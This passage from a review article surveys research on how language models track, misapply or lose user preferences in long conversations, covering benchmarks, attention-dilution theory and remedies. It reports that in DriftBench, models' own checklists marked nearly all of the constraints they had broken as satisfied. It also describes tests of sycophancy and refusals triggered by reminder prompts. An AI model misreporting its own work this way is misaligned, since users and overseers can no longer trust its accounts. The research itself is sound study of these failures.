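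The life event is hard to find because it has little in common with the question. A conversation about a restaurant fire, for example, doesn't resemble a request for a confidence boost. Keyword search found the life-event conversation for 18.5% of the questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%. The search returned only ten turns from a history of 4,300, so one that returned hundreds might do better.

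Memory systems that condense the history didn't solve the problem either. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with Mem0, the fact-extracting system mentioned earlier, and 19.3% with the full history. In another trial, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon read only the relevant conversations and wrote notes of up to 400 words. The instructions were to record any preference that had changed. Answering from these notes, they scored 21.5% and 42.0%, both lower than their scores with the conversations themselves. A model that doesn't recognize a change while taking notes will leave it out, so the evidence isn't available when the model answers.

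### Changes that the user states outright

Stating the new preference plainly helps, but the old one usually stays in the transcript, and the model can still follow it. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of values for the same item and asked for the current one. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, gave 333 wrong answers, 331 of which were earlier values of the right item. Even GPT-4o sometimes returned an old value when there were 64 of them, but it made no mistakes on equally long prompts without any changes, so the competing values caused the errors, not length alone.

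A test with invented dialogues is closer to ordinary use than one in which a user changes their mind 64 times. In it, a user first says they learn best visually, later says they prefer reading, and then remarks that visual "was an earlier choice" and no longer applies. When the experimenters moved remarks like this closer to the question, Qwen gave the old preference 36.7% of the time instead of 14.8%. GPT-4o never gave the old preference. Remarks that correctly labeled a preference as outdated therefore distracted Qwen, the smaller model, and distracted it more when they were recent.

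The same work suggests that multiple-choice tests hide some of models' reliance on outdated preferences. On a set of questions about changed preferences, Qwen was about equally accurate whether it chose from options or wrote its own answers. But the old preference accounted for 82.1% of its errors when it wrote its own answers and 29.4% when it chose from options. HorizonBench is multiple-choice, so its average of 29.2% may understate this reliance when models write freely.

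Users can also make the mistake easier by asking a question that assumes an outdated fact is still true. *STALE* (2026) includes such questions and later remarks that invalidate an earlier memory without mentioning it.

### When a preference holds but doesn't apply

When a situation calls for an exception to a user's preference, the assistant should remember the preference but leave it out of that one answer. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests this with 1,227 pairs of situations. Within each pair, the user's preference and request stay the same, and only the situation differs. For example, a user who thinks food is worth ordering only if it is mouth-numbingly hot asks, "What should I order?" In one situation, they are eating alone at a noodle place. In the other, which calls for an exception, they are sharing a bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce.

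The preference comes in a list of 16 stored facts about the user. The situation follows, then up to five exchanges of filler, then the request. In one version of the test, the model chooses from four replies, which are the same in both situations. In the other, it writes its own. A pair counts as a success only if the model uses the preference where it fits, sets it aside where it doesn't, and answers the request in both cases. (The multiple-choice version counts any on-topic reply as an answer.)

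| Model | Success, choosing a reply | Success, writing a reply | Used the preference in both written replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
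| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Most models chose the right replies for more than half of the pairs, but when they wrote their own replies, all eight usually applied the preference regardless of the situation. This was true even of pairs where the same model had chosen both replies correctly. The two success rates aren't directly comparable, because the written test is scored more strictly and leaves out pairs where the model hedged with something like "X if you're alone, Y if you have company". The last column shows the overuse of preferences more directly. This is the opposite of the failure in PrefEval, probably because PairPref, like PERG, gives the model a list of the user's preferences.

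Some of the failures are debatable. One user drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee and has just enough credit for the self-serve urn at a market. When Claude Opus 5 was given options to choose from, it picked the house drip coffee. When it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn, spend the credit on food and walk to a better coffee shop later. The model judge marked the written reply as a failure because the advice didn't stay within the user's credit, but a person who refuses all other coffee might be happy with it.

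People have checked the situations but not the judge's marks. Two annotators reviewed 200 pairs, about half of them revised beforehand, and both agreed with the intended labels for 90%. They disagreed more about replies. Both rejected the reply that followed the preference in 82.5% of the situations that called for an exception. No one rated the replies that the models wrote themselves, so the success rates of 4% to 18% for those replies could be too low, although disagreements on this scale would hardly close the gap.

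Irrelevant memories weren't the cause here either. When Lu and colleagues cut the list from 16 facts to five, the multiple-choice success rates of five models changed by −2.0 to +4.6 points. Replacing the other 15 facts with ones on distant topics also made little difference. Making the model consider the situation as a separate question did matter. A model asked only whether a preference was relevant to the request said yes to nearly everything. When a model had to decide separately whether the preference was relevant and whether to apply it in this situation, it applied the preference in 87.9% of the situations that called for it and 25.2% of those that didn't.

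### Moods and social pressure

When later talk is noise, the assistant must hold on to the user's trait. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces PERSIST, a test with conversations of about 13 turns in three phases. In the anchoring phase, the user establishes their preferences. In the fluctuation phase, they make vague or temporary remarks. In the confrontation phase, the conversation puts pressure on one of those preferences through one of six appeals: to authority, what everyone else does, emotion, urgency, a favour owed or a relationship.

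A test like this needs a rule for when a remark should change the assistant's model of the user. Zhang and colleagues label each remark with one of three decisions. The examples here are invented.

| Decision | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | The remark is relevant, clear and meant to last, and leaves no contradiction unresolved | "I've switched to tea for good." |
| Defer | The remark may signal a lasting change, but it is ambiguous or conflicts with what the user said before | "I seem to be drinking a lot of tea lately." |
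| Ignore | The remark is unrelated, explicitly temporary, hypothetical or a quotation of someone else | "Just get me instant for this meeting." |

The rule applies to the assistant's lasting picture of the user, so the assistant should ignore both exceptions and noise when updating that picture. It should still order instant coffee for the meeting.

CORE, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, trains a model to make these decisions. For each kind of preference, it keeps a probability b(v) for every possible value v, such as coffee or tea. After a new remark, it updates them by

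b_new(v) ∝ b_old(v) · exp(g · Δ(v)),

where Δ(v) is the support that the remark gives to v, and g is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how far the belief may move. Unless the decision is "commit", g is zero and nothing changes.

An example with invented numbers shows why the control matters. Suppose a system puts an 80% chance on the user preferring coffee and 20% on tea, and each passing complaint about coffee favours tea by one unit of Δ. If the system always uses g = 1, it divides the odds on coffee by e, about 2.72, after each complaint. The odds fall from 4 to 1.47 and then to 0.54, so after two complaints the system believes the user prefers tea. With g = 0, the chance of coffee stays at 80% however often the user complains. But a system that always used g = 0 could never learn that the user had switched.

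Zhang and colleagues compared CORE with several other methods, all built on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024. The strongest of these other methods were MemoryBank, which keeps a written memory of the user, and RLPA, which trains a model to build a user profile during conversation.

| Method | Kept the preference under pressure | Avoided giving in to pressure | Correct belief after reliable evidence |
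|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryBank | 68.4% | 62.8% | 65.7% |
| RLPA | 71.9% | 66.1% | 68.8% |
| CORE | 80.8% | 76.4% | 71.7% |

The first two measures come from PERSIST, and a model that never changed its belief about a user would do very well on both. The last column checks for this using a separate test, ALOE, which covers moments when reliable evidence should change or confirm the model's belief. CORE's advantage over RLPA is mostly in resisting pressure, where it scored 9 to 10 points higher. It scored only 3 points higher at getting the belief right after good evidence.

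However, in a further check, CORE adopted an explicit, lasting change at once and a tentative one after the user confirmed it. The check gives figures only for CORE, so it doesn't show whether CORE adapts faster or slower than its rivals. CORE also resisted pressure better once the user had established a preference. It wrongly committed to a change 20.9% of the time when the pressure came before any preference and 11.6% when it came after. RLPA's rate was 31.6% when the pressure came before.

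### What to do with weak evidence

The "defer" cases are the hardest, and deferring a remark risks losing it if the system doesn't record it. CORE keeps no lasting record of such remarks, so it can combine several weak hints only while they are all still in its context. It could miss a user's gradual switch from coffee to tea over six months if the user never announces it.

*PreCoMem* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2026) proposes a memory system that stores weak evidence as a hypothesis. The system scores each remark from 0 to 1 by how much it departs from or contradicts what the system remembers, and lowers the score when no related memory is clearly the best match. A score up to 0.2 strengthens the existing memory. A score above 0.6 adds the new fact and weakens the old one. A remark that scores in between becomes a hypothesis with a confidence between 0.50 and 0.70, which later remarks can raise.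 At 0.80 it becomes a fact. Hypotheses about the user fade if they get no further support, so a single odd remark does little harm, but repeated hints about tea can become a fact.

HorizonBench and PERSIST differ on what an assistant should do with such evidence. In HorizonBench, a fire and an award can be enough to require a different style of reply, even though the user never asked for one. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the same events would probably count as ambiguous, so the assistant should keep the old preference for now. A system tuned for one test could do worse on the other.

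In a real conversation, the assistant could ask Mei Ling Chen whether she wants a story or a plan. HorizonBench doesn't allow this, while PERSIST gives credit for it. CORE learns when to ask as well as when to update, but it still failed to ask in 18.4% of cases that called for a question. Without its training in asking, that figure rose to 42.7%.

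## Why does irrelevant text change the answer?

When an assistant recommends a Thai food festival to a user with a peanut allergy, the sentence about the allergy is usually still in the text the model reads. According to some explanations, irrelevant words may dilute or interfere with the relevant ones inside the model. According to others, the model could report the allergy if asked, but doesn't mention it when the question is about tickets.

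### How irrelevant words dilute relevant ones

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and updates that list in a stack of layers. In every layer, small units called attention heads let each token take in information from the tokens before it. At the last position, where the model is about to produce its next word, a head gives every earlier token a score for how well it matches that position. The head converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, then takes a weighted average of the information at all those tokens. If token i has score sᵢ and carries information vᵢ, then

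weightᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), and the head's output is Σ weightᵢ · vᵢ.

Since the weights add up to 1, every new token, even an irrelevant one, takes a little weight from the others. Suppose the token "peanut" scores s points higher than n other tokens, which all have the same score. Its weight is then eˢ/(eˢ + n).

| Margin s | 1,000 other tokens | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.015 | 0.0015 |
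| 10 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

With a margin of 5, "peanut" gets 13% of the head's attention among 1,000 other tokens but only 0.15% among 100,000. To keep the 13%, the margin would have to grow by ln 100, or about 4.6.

Gu proves a more general version of this in the paper that introduces PAPerBench. The proof assumes that the number of relevant tokens stays fixed and that the scores keep the same distributions as the text grows. The relevant tokens' total share of the weight then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, even if they score higher on average than the rest. If a prediction depends on the text only through this weighted average, the relevant tokens eventually stop affecting it. A(t, d, q) and A(t′, d, q) then become the same answer, so users with and without an allergy get the same generic advice.

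This matches the typical error in PrefEval, where the model answers as if the user had never stated a preference. The formula also gives the right shape, because most of the weight disappears in the first few thousand tokens. But the argument depends on the margin staying the same, and there are two good reasons to doubt that it does.

One option is for a model to learn larger margins. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) shows that sharply focused attention requires large parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. This limits the margin, but the bottom row of the table shows how much a large margin helps. Another option is to multiply every score by ln n. A margin of s then becomes s · ln n, and the weight becomes nˢ/(nˢ + n), which doesn't shrink with length if s is at least 1.

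The other reason is that the margin depends on the question. Nothing in "Should I book tickets?" suggests the word "peanut", but a request to respect the user's preferences might give that word a much higher score. In PrefEval, a reminder restored Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy after ten turns and o1-preview's even after 300, so the models could still use the information at the conversation's full length. If the margin were fixed, the reminder should have done slight harm, because it adds a few tokens.

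PAPerBench's own errors don't fit the theorem well either. Under the theorem, generic answers should become the main error as the text grows, but they were the rarest error at 128,000 tokens in both models that Gu analysed. Real models have many heads and layers, so dilution in some of them may not affect the answer. Gu also notes that later text can't affect attention at earlier positions, because each token draws only on the tokens before it. Trivia that follows the allergy sentence therefore can't change how the model represents that sentence, only how well the model uses it later.

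Dilution more convincingly explains why competing distractors do so much damage. A larger margin over ordinary text doesn't help against distractors that also score highly. If k distractors score as high as the relevant token, its weight is eˢ/((k + 1)eˢ + n). With a margin of 10 and 10,000 ordinary tokens, two such distractors cut the weight from 0.69 to 0.29, and increasing s can't raise it above one third. This fits the *UTILMEM* result that about two look-alike conversations lowered scores by a quarter, although nobody measured attention in that test.

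### Length without distraction

If dilution were the whole problem, a model that gave irrelevant tokens no weight should do as well in a long text as in a short one. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the facts needed for a problem at the start of the text, the question at the end, and up to about 30,000 tokens of essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word.

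With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. The experimenters then replaced the essays with blank spaces, and finally gave the filler an attention weight of zero, so that it only increased the distance between the facts and the question. With 30,000 of these hidden tokens, Llama still lost 21 percentage points on the multiple-choice problems and almost 20 on school arithmetic.

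Dilution can't explain those losses. Du and colleagues point to earlier work on a training bias, in which a model learns to handle some distances between tokens better than others, probably because those distances are more common in its training texts.

However, distance alone does much less harm over short stretches. Mistral 7B's results on school arithmetic allow a rough comparison, though the two experiments started from different scores (71% and 65%).

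| Filler between facts and question | Points lost with essays | Points lost with hidden filler |
|---|---|---|
| 3,750 tokens | 21 | 2 |
| 7,500 tokens | 27 | 5 |
| 15,000 tokens | 29 | 8 |
| 26,000 to 30,000 tokens | 35 | 15 |

At 3,750 tokens, about the length of ten turns in PrefEval, the filler's content mattered far more than its length. At the longest setting, distance could account for over 40% of the loss. Llama and Mistral are small models, and larger ones lost less. With blank filler, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on each of the four tasks.

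In the arithmetic problems, it is also clear which facts matter, so the drop in accuracy can't come from a model failing to recognize that a fact is relevant. Recognizing relevance is the main difficulty when a model has to connect a food festival with a user's allergy.

### Words in the conversation become more likely

Irrelevant text can affect an answer simply through the words it contains. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that a model becomes more likely to produce any word that has already appeared in the text it is given, even a random one, an effect they call contextual entrainment.

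In one example, Llama 3.1 8B completes the sentence "Greece is located on the continent of". With no other text, it confidently gives the right answer, but adding the single word "Asia" in front is enough to distract it. The experimenters ran similar tests on a large set of facts, each preceded by a related fact, an unrelated fact or one random word, and measured the effect on each word's *logit*, the raw score that a model converts into a probability. In all five models, the logits of words that had appeared earlier rose, whether or not those words were relevant.

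Words with an initial probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 could become 10 to 100 times as likely. But a word that starts at 1 in 100,000 reaches at most 1 in 1,000, so entrainment alone will rarely put a random word into an answer. Entrainment matters more when the earlier word was already plausible. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. Related statements sometimes helped, because they showed what kind of answer the question called for.

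Niu and colleagues traced the effect to between 3% and 10% of the attention heads. When they switched these heads off, the output became similar to what the model produced without the extra text.

In a conversation about the festival, entrainment would make "pad thai" a little more likely after the user mentions a partner who loves it. But the user has also said "peanut" and "allergy", so those words should become more likely too, and entrainment can't easily explain a reply that leaves out the allergy. It could contribute when a reply contains someone else's details or an outdated preference, since those words are in the text and suit the question. Unrelated text also slightly lowered the logit of the right answer in four of the models. The exception was the only one trained to follow instructions, the kind people use as an assistant.

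### Following an irrelevant sentence through a model

Making "Asia" more likely doesn't explain why the right answer's own logit should fall. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, studied this in five models, using questions such as "The capital of Germany is". The table shows what happened to the logit of "Berlin" when they put different text before the question.

| Text before the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
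|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

When the logit of "Berlin" falls by 2.3, its odds against any word whose logit stays the same fall to a tenth. In this example, a true sentence about computers does almost as much harm as a false one about Germany. But averaged over many facts, short irrelevant sentences raised the right answer's logit in Qwen2.5-7B by about 0.5, while longer paragraphs lowered it in all five models.

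Kukreja and colleagues followed the effect through the layers:

1. At the word "Germany", the model adds information associated with the country. The irrelevant sentence leaves this essentially unchanged, but the model adds associations at "Computers" as well.
2. Some heads copy words from the irrelevant sentence to the last position, where the model predicts the answer.
3. In the middle layers, other heads pick out words of the type that the question calls for, such as cities. These heads give unrelated text only about 1% of their attention, compared with 19% to 27% for a stated right answer.
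4. A further set, mostly in the later layers, shifts attention towards the irrelevant sentence and contributes less to the right answer. Kukreja and colleagues call these *intrusion heads*.

To find the intrusion heads, the experimenters multiplied each head's attention to the irrelevant text by the drop in that head's direct support for the right answer. They then split each head's output into the part from the irrelevant sentence and the part from everything else. The part from the irrelevant sentence promoted words like "Computers" but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". "Berlin" lost support because the heads passed on less from the question.

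To test whether these heads matter, the experimenters replaced the outputs of twenty of them with the outputs they would have had without the extra text. With long irrelevant paragraphs, this reversed between 23% and 74% of the fall in the right answer's logit, depending on the model. Doing the same to random sets of heads had almost no effect. The intrusion heads therefore cause part of the fall, but only about a quarter to a third of it in four of the five models.

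Intrusion heads also seem to differ from entrainment heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, 17 of the top 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the model, compared with only 3 of the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues identified for one type of question. The two sets have no heads in common, but this is weak evidence because we would expect an overlap of only 0.7 heads by chance.

### Blocking the intrusion

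These findings suggest a repair. Kukreja and colleagues stopped about ten intrusion heads per model, roughly 1% of all heads, from reading the added context at the last position. Each head's remaining attention weights must still add up to 1, so they grow, and the question regains some of its influence. If a head had given 30% of its attention to the context, blocking the context multiplies its other weights by 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

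Blocking ten attention heads recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors on four sets of harder problems. On the arithmetic problems of GSM-IC, an irrelevant sentence lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy from 66% to 38%, and blocking the heads raised it to 51%. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 64% to 47%, then rose to 59% with the heads blocked. Blocking twenty heads recovered only 30% on average, because some of the extra ten also attended to useful context.

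The average is somewhat uncertain. One of its four parts is a 63% recovery on questions about medical abstracts, but an appendix that compares all the methods on the same cases gives 45%, which would lower the average to 52%. On the simple factual questions used to find the heads, a similar block didn't reliably raise the probability of the right answer in Llama or Qwen.

A second method recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy. The experimenters ran the problem without distractors, saved the model's internal state at the last position, and inserted it into the run with distractors, repeating this for every word of the answer. This isn't a practical fix, because the run without distractors already produces an answer unaffected by them. The result is also less informative than it looks, because in all four models the experimenters replaced the state with only two layers left to run. The next word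 is almost settled by then, so a recovery close to 100% would be expected.

All five models are small by current standards, date from 2024 or earlier, and are base models, which continue text but have not been trained as assistants. The experimenters traced the pathway on short factual prompts and another simple completion task, none of which involved a user's traits or a multi-turn conversation. The model also learned the right answer in the Germany example during training, whereas a user's allergy appears only in the conversation.

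That last difference is a serious obstacle to the repair because the block doesn't determine which context is relevant, so someone has to specify what the heads may not read. When a useful sentence followed an irrelevant one, blocking both made the right answer less likely in three of the five models. Applied to a whole conversation, the same block might hide the peanut allergy from the heads along with the irrelevant text about the moons of Mars.

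Kukreja and colleagues tested up to 300 tokens of irrelevant text and found that the harm to the right answer stopped growing at about 50. This one detail does match the behaviour of assistants in PrefEval, where most of the damage came within the first five turns. But Kukreja's texts were short, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

### Models that can state a constraint and still break it

Even without interference inside the model, a reply may ignore the allergy because the model gives the usual answer to the question without checking whether anything about this user should change it. A reminder would then help by prompting that check.

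DriftBench, a test of research planning, shows how far a model's answers can depart from constraints it can still restate. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints. Over six turns, a simulated user pushed for improvements with requests such as "Make it more novel". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation, so the question couldn't influence the plan.

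The models' restatements of the constraints were 97.3% accurate, and the main exception was a model whose output hit a length limit. Yet many of the final plans no longer met the constraints. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged the runs, the share in which the model restated the constraints correctly but stretched or broke at least one ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, the share ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%.

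These rates depend too much on the judge to be taken literally, and most of the breaches Opus found stretched a constraint. The change under pressure is more reliable. On a scale from 0 to 4, both judges scored plans written under pressure about a third of a point lower than single-turn plans. People who rated 109 of the plans found a violation in 7.7% of the single-turn plans and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

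The models also rarely reported their own breaches. They were instructed to finish with a checklist of the constraints. For five of the models, these checklists included 229 constraints that the judge considered stretched or broken, and 223 of those were marked as satisfied.

In DriftBench, the user's requests conflict directly with the brief, so it doesn't test irrelevant text. When the user only said "Continue", adherence fell much less. The conversations never filled more than 6.3% of a model's context window, so forgetting is an unlikely cause of the drop. Models may adhere to a user's allergy restrictions more reliably than these results suggest, because they broke only 2.5% of prohibitions, compared with 19.8% of limits on resources.

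In DriftBench, asking the models to review the brief twice during the conversation lowered the rate of known violations from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B but barely changed it for Llama 3.3 70B. In PrefEval, a one-sentence reminder fixed almost all the failures after ten turns. The models in PrefEval were probably overlooking the preference, whereas those in DriftBench registered the constraints and still wrote plans that broke them.

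A separate test with nearly the same name, DRIFT-BENCH, uses problems in which constraints build up over several turns. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, found that when a program pointed out contradictions between constraints, 98% to 100% of the remaining errors were answers that silently broke an earlier commitment. The percentage is high partly because the program had removed most of the other errors, but the result still shows that a consistent record of what the user wants doesn't guarantee an answer that follows it.

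### Does reasoning before the answer help?

A model that writes out its reasoning could restate the user's allergy before it answers. This may be why o1-preview did better than other strong models in PrefEval, but it differed from them in other ways too, and most of its lead was gone after 300 turns.

Irrelevant text lowers the scores of even reasoning models on NoisyBench, the test by Lee and colleagues. The table gives each model's average score over the eleven test sets and the percentage of it that the model lost.

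| Model | Score without additions | Lost with random chats | Lost with misleading material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 19.6% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 23.8% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 19.3% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 58.8 | 16.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 58.4 | 20.4% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 32.4 | 29.2% | 80.6% |

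The last figure exaggerates the loss because Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which drops sharply when a single score is close to zero, and this model scored 0.8% on one set of customer-service tasks. With an ordinary average, its loss would be 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss with random chats would shrink less, from 19.6% to 16%.

More reasoning didn't help against the misleading material. Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. With misleading material, the longer answers were less accurate on every test set they examined. Without it, longer answers did better on some sets and worse on others. The extra reasoning may not have caused the mistakes, because a model that has already gone wrong may also write more. They didn't repeat the analysis with random chats, which are more like the unrelated turns in a conversation.

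NoisyBench also covers only reasoning models, so it can't show whether irrelevant text hurts them more or less than models that answer immediately. For a question about the festival, reasoning gives the model a chance to bring up the allergy, an advantage that most of the benchmark's problems don't offer. It also gives the model more room to dwell on the partner's love of pad thai.

### Which explanation fits which failure?

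| Failure | Best explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a preference after a few unrelated turns | The model doesn't bring it up unasked | A reminder repairs nearly all of it at the same length |
| Missing a preference after hundreds of turns, even with a reminder | Dilution or distance | Distance alone lowers accuracy in small models |
| Following another person's wish or an outdated preference | The competing passage matches the question better, perhaps with help from entrainment | A few similar passages do more harm than the same amount of unrelated text |
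| Breaking a constraint that the model can restate | The model doesn't apply what it has in view | DriftBench, and the failures that Feng and colleagues couldn't repair by stating the trait |
| Doing worse on a self-contained problem after random chats | Interference of the kind that intrusion heads cause | The question supplies everything needed, so there is no trait to find |

The first row is the best supported, because adding the reminder changes nothing else about the conversation. The last row is the least certain, because nobody has looked for intrusion heads in the large models that NoisyBench tested.

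The explanations also overlap, because one can describe the model's behaviour and another the cause inside the model. For example, the model may not bring up a peanut allergy because a question about tickets gives the word "peanut" a low attention score. A reminder might then work by raising that score. An experimenter could test this in an open model that ignores the allergy only when the reminder is missing, by measuring attention to the allergy sentence with and without the reminder. If attention hardly changed, the model would already have been attending to the sentence, and the problem would be how it used the information.

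## What makes the answers more stable, and does it make models overuse what they know?

When an assistant overlooks a peanut allergy that is still in its context, a developer can add a reminder, search the history for the relevant passage, have the model criticize its own draft, or train it on good examples. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies on questions where a user's trait matters. A remedy can do well on such questions simply by making the model use traits more often, which doesn't help with questions where they are irrelevant, such as when the next train leaves.

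### Reminders

PrefEval's one-sentence reminder tells the model to consider the user's stated preferences. Zhao and colleagues also gave the reminder to the three stronger models they had tested only on restaurant questions.

| Model | 10 turns, no reminder | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns, no reminder | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
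| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After ten turns, the reminder helped all three models. After 300 turns, it raised o1-preview's score from 14% to 98% but had no effect on the other two. The reasoning o1-preview does before each reply may have helped, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model that doesn't reason first, still scored about 55% after 300 turns with a reminder, averaged over all topics.

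In *CURATE*, adding the reminder "Consider my personal risks, sensitivities and constraints when you make recommendations for me" to the start of the final question raised the average pass rate to 94.6%, and the Llama models passed every case. The generic instruction "Be helpful and harmless" raised the average only from 47.8% to 51.5%. It probably helped so little because a rave is harmless for most people, so the instruction doesn't point the model to this user's epilepsy.

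With either reminder, the model no longer has to recognize that something the user said earlier matters, which is part of what the tests are meant to measure. The reminder in *CURATE* also specifies the kind of information to look for. High scores with a reminder therefore don't show that a model would look for relevant information without one.

A developer also has to add the reminder to every message, because knowing when it is needed is the original problem. Neither PrefEval nor *CURATE* includes questions where the user's trait is irrelevant. Suppose, with invented figures, that a trait matters in 5 of a user's 100 questions, and that a permanent reminder raises the number of these that the model answers well from one to five. If the reminder also puts an unwanted personal detail into a tenth of the other 95 answers, it improves four answers and spoils nine or ten. That would be worthwhile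 if the trait were a severe allergy, but not if it were a taste in films.

### Retrieval

In PrefEval's retrieval method, a program picks the five earlier exchanges closest in meaning to the question and copies them into the prompt. This worked best for most of the six models that Zhao and colleagues tested in full, but for Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral 8x7B, the reminder did about as well or better.

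RealPref shows more clearly when retrieval is worth using. Guo and colleagues compared it with a reminder and with three worked examples, in histories of 142,000 tokens with most of the filler at the end. All three methods helped the GPT-5 models about equally, so the reminder was the most efficient choice. Retrieval did best for Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In histories of 247,000 tokens, with 210,000 of them after the last personal conversation, retrieval became the best method for the GPT-5 models too. This fits the PrefEval results, in which a reminder was often no longer enough after 300 turns. Guo and colleagues ran each condition only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

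Retrieval depends on the question resembling the passage needed to answer it. A question about how to stay active uses many of the same words as an earlier complaint about the gym. A question about a monster truck rally shares fewer words with a remark about an intense fear of loud noises, so a search could easily miss the remark, just as keyword search usually missed the life events in HorizonBench.

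Guo and colleagues also tested preferences that a user never expressed but that follow from their other preferences. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may well want eco-friendly cleaning products. All the models did worse on these inferred preferences than on the original ones. However, every model outside the GPT-5 series did better on inferred preferences with a reminder than on original preferences without one. A reminder can therefore encourage a model to apply what it knows about a user to new subjects, which is useful if the inference is sound but otherwise presumptuous.

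### Self-criticism, worked examples and training

A model can also write an answer, check whether it respects the user's preferences, and revise it. On PrefEval's open questions, this self-criticism worked better than no help but worse than the one-sentence reminder. On multiple-choice questions, it could lower scores sharply. The table shows the two Claude 3 models' multiple-choice scores with 84,000 tokens of conversation. Guessing would score 25%.

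| Method | Higher-scoring model | Lower-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 53% | 46% |
| Self-criticism | 37% | 28% |
| Reminder | 82% | 76% |
| Retrieval | 81% | 81% |

Zhao and colleagues read the revisions and found that models that couldn't retrieve the preference tended to invent one, then switch away from their first choice. This made the answer wrong when the first choice had been right.

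In PrefEval, worked examples of how to reason from a preference to a suitable answer also helped less than the reminder. In PERG, they reduced Mistral 7B's wrong answers, but the model still often ignored the preference.

The invented preferences and refusals described earlier are side effects of prompts like these. Retrieval led Mixtral to invent fewer preferences, presumably because it showed the model the real one. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 99% with a reminder after ten turns, so the reminder can have caused few of its refusals at that length.

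Training can remove the need for a reminder. Zhao and colleagues had Mistral 7B answer PrefEval's questions with a reminder and no unrelated turns, then trained it to give the same answers with zero, five or ten unrelated turns inserted. They trained it on 80% of the topics and tested it on the rest. Without a reminder, the trained model beat the untrained model with retrieval, previously the best method. Training with ten unrelated turns carried over to 70-turn conversations much better than training with fewer.

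The trained model's attention to the preference while writing was also higher, by up to about 5%. Low attention may have been part of the original problem, but attention could also have risen because the answers improved. A bigger concern is that every question in PrefEval depends on the preference, so the training included no examples where the model should leave it out. Nobody checked whether the trained model mentioned preferences where they didn't belong.

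### When memory turns up everywhere

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, tested for this opposite error in assistants with a memory system. They started from long dialogues between pairs of people, treated one person as the user and the other as the assistant, and generated 1,700 questions for 20 users. The questions test three kinds of over-personalization:

- **Irrelevance.** The question doesn't call for personal details. For example, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Some questions are bait, which resembles the user's interests without being about them.
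- **Repetition.** The user asks many different questions related to one interest, and the replies should not keep reusing the same details. *PersonaMem-v3* includes a similar task.
- **Sycophancy.** The question invites the model to accept a false fact, a memory that the user never shared, or the user's side of a moral dispute.

The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results with different memory systems. In the first three columns, 100 means no over-personalization. The last column comes from LoCoMo, a separate test of how well the system recalls the user's history.

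| Memory system | Irrelevant questions | Bait | Overall | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 83.1 | – |
| Simple retrieval | 77.6 | 59.0 | 56.0 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 46.3 | 6.1 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 40.5 | 56.8 |
| MemOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 41.9 | 77.9 |

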